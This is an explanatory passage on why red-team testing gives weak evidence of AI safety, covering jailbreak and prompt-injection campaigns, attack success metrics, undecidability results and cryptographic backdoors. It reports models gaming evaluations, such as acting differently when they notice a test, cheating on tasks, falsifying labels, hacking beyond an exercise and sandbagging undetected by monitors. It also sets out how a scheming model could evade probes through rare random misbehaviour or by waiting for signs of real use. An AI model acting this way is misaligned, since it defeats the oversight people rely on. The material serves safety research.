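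If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which type of model the team faced, because failure is equally likely with either. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one failed campaign provides with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. A team's record of breaking unsafe models is therefore not enough to determine how much evidence its failures provide.

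Each campaign counts as one independent trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would raise the total from 3.17 bits to 317 and divide the odds by about 10^95. To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Estimating q1 requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A handful of trials would also leave the rate very uncertain. If a team broke the reference model in nine of ten campaigns, the 95% interval for q1 would run from about 56% to 99.7%. With q0 = 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target could then provide anywhere from about 1 bit to 8.5 bits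 of evidence. Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### What the large campaigns found

Two of the largest recent campaigns targeted AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on one of them, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. Dziemian and colleagues describe the other competition. Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack Claude in February 2025, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results.

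| Campaign | Participants | Attempts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four teams won prizes, one for passing all eight levels with a universal jailbreak |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes in 44 scenarios; all 22 models failed on every target behaviour |
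| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published March 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 successes in 41 scenarios; all 13 models failed at least sometimes |

In the two agent competitions, every model failed. If a campaign of this size breaks safe and unsafe models alike, q1 and q0 are both close to 1, and its success provides almost no evidence about whether a model is safe. The number of scenarios in which a model fails is still useful. In the Arena, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

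It is harder to tell whether new kinds of failure were still appearing at the end. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But the curves show total successes rather than kinds of failure, and participants could have kept succeeding by reusing attacks they already knew. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge added new behaviours every week, which would have produced new failures even if participants had exhausted the earlier ones.

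A plot of distinct kinds of failure against the number of attempts would answer the question better. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) does this for AI agents that look for security flaws in ordinary software. It tracks confirmed flaws, types of flaw and false alarms over three independent runs on each target. On average, the number of types grew fairly steadily. But in one run, confirmed flaws began to level off while false alarms kept accumulating, which suggested that further searching was becoming less worthwhile. Red teams could publish the same curves for language models. The Good-Turing estimate isn't a reliable substitute, because its guarantee requires independent probes.

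### Measuring the diversity of a search

A program that looks only for successful attacks tends to repeat whatever worked last. Many automated systems therefore reward varied prompts, but the usual measures of variety can miss repetition. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares scores based on shared word sequences, sentence meaning and harmful topic. For the topic score, a safety model turns each prompt-response pair into a list of numbers that represents its topic. The score is one minus the average similarity between each pair and its nearest neighbours, so it is zero if all the pairs have the same topic.

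One earlier program kept writing stories about assassins. It scored 0.21 for diversity of wording, almost the same as Ding and colleagues' program at 0.22, but 0.01 for diversity of topic, against 0.14 for theirs. But the topic score depends heavily on which safety model is used to compute it. When Ding and colleagues tried a different one, a set of prompts solely about economic harm scored as more diverse than any of three sets that each covered many topics.

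"Coverage" has several meanings too. Wei and colleagues count a category as covered if at least one prompt in it produces a clear failure. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 safety policies with eight languages and counts each of the 112 combinations as covered only if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and are sufficiently different from each other. If 500 prompts succeeded in every combination, coverage would be 100% by the first definition and zero by the second. The stricter definition is useful for comparing attack programs, but it would badly mislead a tester looking for rare failures.

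Hu and colleagues also count distinct topics among the successful prompts and measure how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. With a fixed computing budget, improving one score often worsens another. For example, repeating one effective trick raises coverage but reduces the number of topics. Low coverage can mean that the model is safe or that the attacker is weak.

### Comparing systems by attack success

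People often rank models by attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is sound only if it measures the same quantity accurately for both systems.

One published comparison of two attack methods failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. But they sampled 392 responses per request with their method and judged the most promising one, while they sampled only one response with the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

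Repeated attempts alone can make an attack method look effective. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an early Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses vary widely, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of that method's apparent success may have come from repetition.

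A judge's errors can make one system look safer than another when both fail equally often, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose two systems each fail on half of the attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, the measured attack success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, the measured rate is 46%.

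*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It reports an automated campaign that used 7,826 harmful requests and made hundreds of thousands of attempts against three Claude models. The same five judge models checked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This applies one standard to all three targets, although the panel could still misread one model's responses more often than another's.

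Success rates also depend on the denominator. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7%, using user sessions as the denominator. Someone who compared that 12.7% with the Arena's 3.2% of attempts might wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as safe within a year.

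Comparisons within the Arena are more convincing, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of people, and simple programs checked for the harmful action in nearly all scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues later ran the same collection of attacks on every model, Opus was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini had been the weakest model in the competition, but 45% of these attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Qwen3 VL. The evidence that Opus resisted these attacks best is therefore fairly strong, but the order of the weakest models depends on which attacks are counted.

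## Behaviour that probes do not reveal

When a red team finds nothing, hiring more people or testing for another month helps only if some of the extra probes could expose the failure. If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, it will pass all additional prompts that look like tests, however many the team tries.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this problem as a theorem with three assumptions:

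1. The evaluator sees only the model's behaviour, and only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on some signal that distinguishes tests from real use.
3. At least two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

Both systems therefore produce any given set of test results with the same probability, so no method of scoring those results can distinguish between them. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

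The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption. As with Yao's theorem about finite audits, it remains an open question whether training produces such a pair. The signal makes the problem worse than an ordinary untested input. Each new probe has at least a small chance of finding an isolated failure, but if a model misbehaves only in the absence of a signal that every test contains, more tests of the same kind cannot find the misbehaviour.

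In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around a bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent always avoids the lava. A second agent takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. Adding a million test layouts with guardrails wouldn't distinguish the two agents, but adding a few without guardrails probably would.

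The second agent may simply have learned to rely on a cue that was always there in training, with no intent to deceive. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from strategic behaviour, but the test results look the same in both cases.

More realistic tests reduce the problem, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much of it remains. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely, and let I be the information, in bits, that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most

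√(2I).

If I is 0.005 bits, for example, no behaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in real use than in tests. This bound is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose the tests imitate real use perfectly, except that one real conversation in a million contains something that no test does. I is then about half a millionth of a bit, but a model that misbehaved only in those conversations would still do so about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

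Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and behave differently when the prompt didn't. This shows such models can exist, but it doesn't show that developers produce them by accident.

### How often models notice tests

Current models often notice that they are being tested. In its simulation of internal Codex use, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real traffic was 0.76%. Astra also had about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as Sol, and the difference was just as large when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can notice a test without writing it down.

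Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own tests of Astra, 41.1% at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because there was so much test awareness and testing lasted only three days.

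Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. The institute doesn't yet know whether that is the case.

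Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to something the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that this awareness had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

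Running the same task with and without an obvious cue measures the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the cue, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if the result holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious benchmarks could underestimate its cheating about fivefold.

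*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that estimates how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each benchmark is to recognise as a test. A developer could use it to decide which test suites to rebuild first.

### What red-teaming can show about scheming

The most worrying case is scheming, in which a model behaves well in tests so that it can act against its developers later. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a red team might well catch a scheming model, but that a failed search can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

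Suppose a developer wants to block 95% of scheming models and no more than 10% of the others. A scheming model then passes 5% of the time and any other model 90% of the time, so passing has to be about 18 times as likely for a model that isn't scheming as for one that is. (Redwood Research rounds this to 20.) Even a method that classifies both types of model correctly 90% of the time provides a factor of only nine. Redwood Research thinks that red-teaming might provide a factor of two, and that ten would be very hard to reach.

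A scheming model could evade probes by acting only on conclusive evidence that the situation is real. For example, it might wait for a context of a million tokens that includes convincing research papers written after its training. Evaluators could try to fake such a context, but the model may recognise patterns in real papers that the evaluators have overlooked.

A model that can't recognise tests could still evade them by misbehaving very rarely and at random. Redwood Research suggests that a developer might be able to run 0.1% as many test inputs as the model will receive in use. For a billion real inputs, that is a million probes. If the model misbehaves on one input in ten million, the probes have less than a 10% chance of catching it, but it will misbehave about 100 times in use. This strategy fails if the model gets only a few chances to do serious harm, because misbehaving so rarely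 means passing up most of them.

Automated attacks can make almost any current model do something bad, so finding a failure by searching harder doesn't show that the model was scheming. In Kaur's terms, an aggressive search raises both elicitation rates, and the result is informative only if they stay far apart. With a scheming model, the elicitation rate depends partly on the model's strategy, so a red team's record against other models may be a poor guide to how often it will succeed.

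These objections apply to relying on red-teaming alone. Redwood Research still recommends some red-teaming, because the first scheming models may be careless and easy to trick.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A person can also plant hidden behaviour. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model for a customer can give it a secret trigger that no efficient black-box test will find. Their method uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to set off the trigger.

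The proof therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge in a feasible amount of time. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

Random probes would quickly find Yao's hidden trigger, but a signature used as a trigger can be too long to guess. Adaptive search doesn't help, because an almost correct signature gets the same response as random text.

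The result applies to models that someone has tampered with, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers. It also doesn't rule out a complete test. If signatures are 512 bits long, a suite that tried all 2^512 of them (about 10^154) with a suitable prompt would set off the trigger, but nobody could run that many tests.

### What the undecidability proofs cover

Some authors argue that even unlimited time and money would not be enough to establish that an AI system is safe, because the question is undecidable. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, in which no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

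*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to programs that an AI assistant writes. A gatekeeper has to decide from each program's code whether to let it run, and no program may ever perform a certain forbidden action. One such program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper can't certify it without settling the conjecture.

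Pérez-Acle proves that this problem is general. A gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the forbidden action occurs. But no gatekeeper who follows a set of rules with checkable evidence can approve all the safe programs without also approving an unsafe one.

A time limit makes the question decidable, since a checker can run the program for that long and watch. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before time runs out is wrong. Pérez-Acle also argues that limiting memory doesn't help much. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible states, and a checker may need roughly that many steps, which would take some 40 billion years at a trillion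 steps a second. But such cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs.

These theorems matter for coding agents, but they apply to the programs the model writes, not to the model itself. A developer can also run the code in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action, without having to predict what the code will do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) addresses the AI system itself. It treats a general AI as able to carry out any computation, with unlimited memory. It then applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. So no method can correctly determine, for every system of this type, whether it is safe.

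Gumbau Mezquita also states that, without unlimited memory, the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search. It becomes undecidable again only if the guarantee must cover all possible finite systems at once. He adds that checking even a single finite system can be intractable in the worst case. That result concerns the hardest specifications, so it doesn't establish that a particular language model is hard to check against a particular rule.

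Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that any set of guardrails lets some harmful prompt through. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a checker could prove that every program which outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a billion bits. A program far shorter than that could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the prompt. This would contradict the proof. The checker can therefore never prove such a statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

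But the unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks everything can't prove such statements either, yet no attack gets past it. Vassilev's second theorem covers models with a finite context window, the most text they can take in at once, but it uses the same statement, so it has the same gap. Vassilev also observes, without needing either theorem, that context windows are now so large that nobody could test every text that fits.

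### A complete test that nobody can run

A language model with a fixed context length has a finite number of possible inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if inputs are L bits long and the network always finishes its computation, a tester can determine whether it is aligned by trying all 2^L inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000 full-length inputs, more than any conceivable computer could test.

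The fixed length matters because putting a model in a loop, as agent software does, can remove the guarantee that it stops, Melo and colleagues warn. If the agent can also keep unlimited notes outside its context, it no longer has a fixed number of states, and the undecidability results may apply. A hard limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

The complete test would also reveal the hidden behaviour described above. It would contain every conversation the model could have in real use, including every signature that fits in the context and every research paper that might trigger a scheming model. Nothing in a conversation would then distinguish real use from a test, so the third assumption of Santos-Grueiro's theorem would be false. If the model gets a signal from outside its prompt, such as a clock, the tester has to vary that too.

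A finite set of tests is therefore enough for a fixed language model, but any such set is too large to run unless the tester can justify some assumption about how the model fails. If a system has no complete finite set of tests, the developer has to change the system, for example by limiting its steps or memory. If a complete set exists but is too large, it may be enough to learn more about the model, since a shorter list of possible systems can have a much smaller hitting set.

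### Results expire

Test results describe only the version of a system that was tested. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of its scale for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets with little human direction, if it has suitable tools and access. Tests that placed earlier models below this level could not show that Astra would stay below it, and running more tests on those models would not have revealed the change.

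A product can change without a new model. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3 and on September 29 added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. These agents may reach situations that don't occur in a single coding task, so the earlier tests don't necessarily cover them.

Repeating the same tests on each new version solves only part of the problem, because the tests may become less informative. If a new model recognises a benchmark more often than the old one did, the same score is weaker evidence. The rise in test awareness from Sol to Astra suggests this is already happening.

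Gumbau Mezquita considers the extreme case of a system that rewrites itself. Under certain conditions, no procedure can determine in every case whether a modification will keep a safe system safe. This result again depends on allowing arbitrary programs. If each version is a model with a fixed context, a tester could in principle produce the next version and try every input, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation required. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that if a new version of any system starts work before its tests are finished, it runs unchecked for a time. Developers can avoid this by waiting, and OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass certain alignment tests before staff can use them.

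### Evidence from inside the model

Passing a probe rules out only the systems that would have failed it. Evidence about how a model works can rule out a whole class of systems at once, including ones that would pass every test anyone could feasibly run.

In the password example, suppose a small network computes a score from the number of pages, and the model reveals the password if the score is high enough. If none of the network's weights is negative and no unit's output ever falls when its input rises, more pages can never lower the score. Someone who read the weights could therefore prove what the first tester assumed, that a model which fails at one length also fails at every greater length. This rules out all 999 systems that fail only at a single length below 1,000 pages, so a model that passes one probe at 1,000 pages would also pass at every shorter length.

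For more complicated networks, Melo and colleagues mention a method that divides the inputs into regions where the network follows a linear formula. A checker can then go through the regions instead of the individual inputs. This can save a lot of work on a small network, but a large one may have far too many regions to check. Melo and colleagues would prefer developers to build systems from components with proven properties, so that they never have to analyse an arbitrary network.

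Nothing comparable exists yet for a frontier language model. Researchers can read some information from a model's internal states, but this gives them statistical evidence about particular transcripts, not a proof about every input. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This supports the second assumption of Santos-Grueiro's theorem, so testers have to keep test-aware systems among the possibilities they consider.

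A readout could remove scheming models from the list only if it were reliable when it found nothing. Developers could estimate its reliability by training models with known hidden behaviour and counting how many it detects. A readout that missed 5% of these models and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones would give the factor of 18 that Redwood Research's hypothetical developer needs. The estimate would carry over to a new model only if naturally occurring scheming and the planted kind looked similar inside the network. Santos-Grueiro regards it as an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour rather than a habit that appears only in tests.

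The model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal states but is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected by the monitors. OpenAI is looking into monitors that read the model's activations instead of its written reasoning.

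For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also described a trigger that stays hidden even from someone who can read every weight. This result requires a stronger cryptographic assumption. The methods for estimating very small failure probabilities from activations might eventually help with failures that aren't deliberately hidden, but Wu and Hilton tested them only on single tokens from tiny models.
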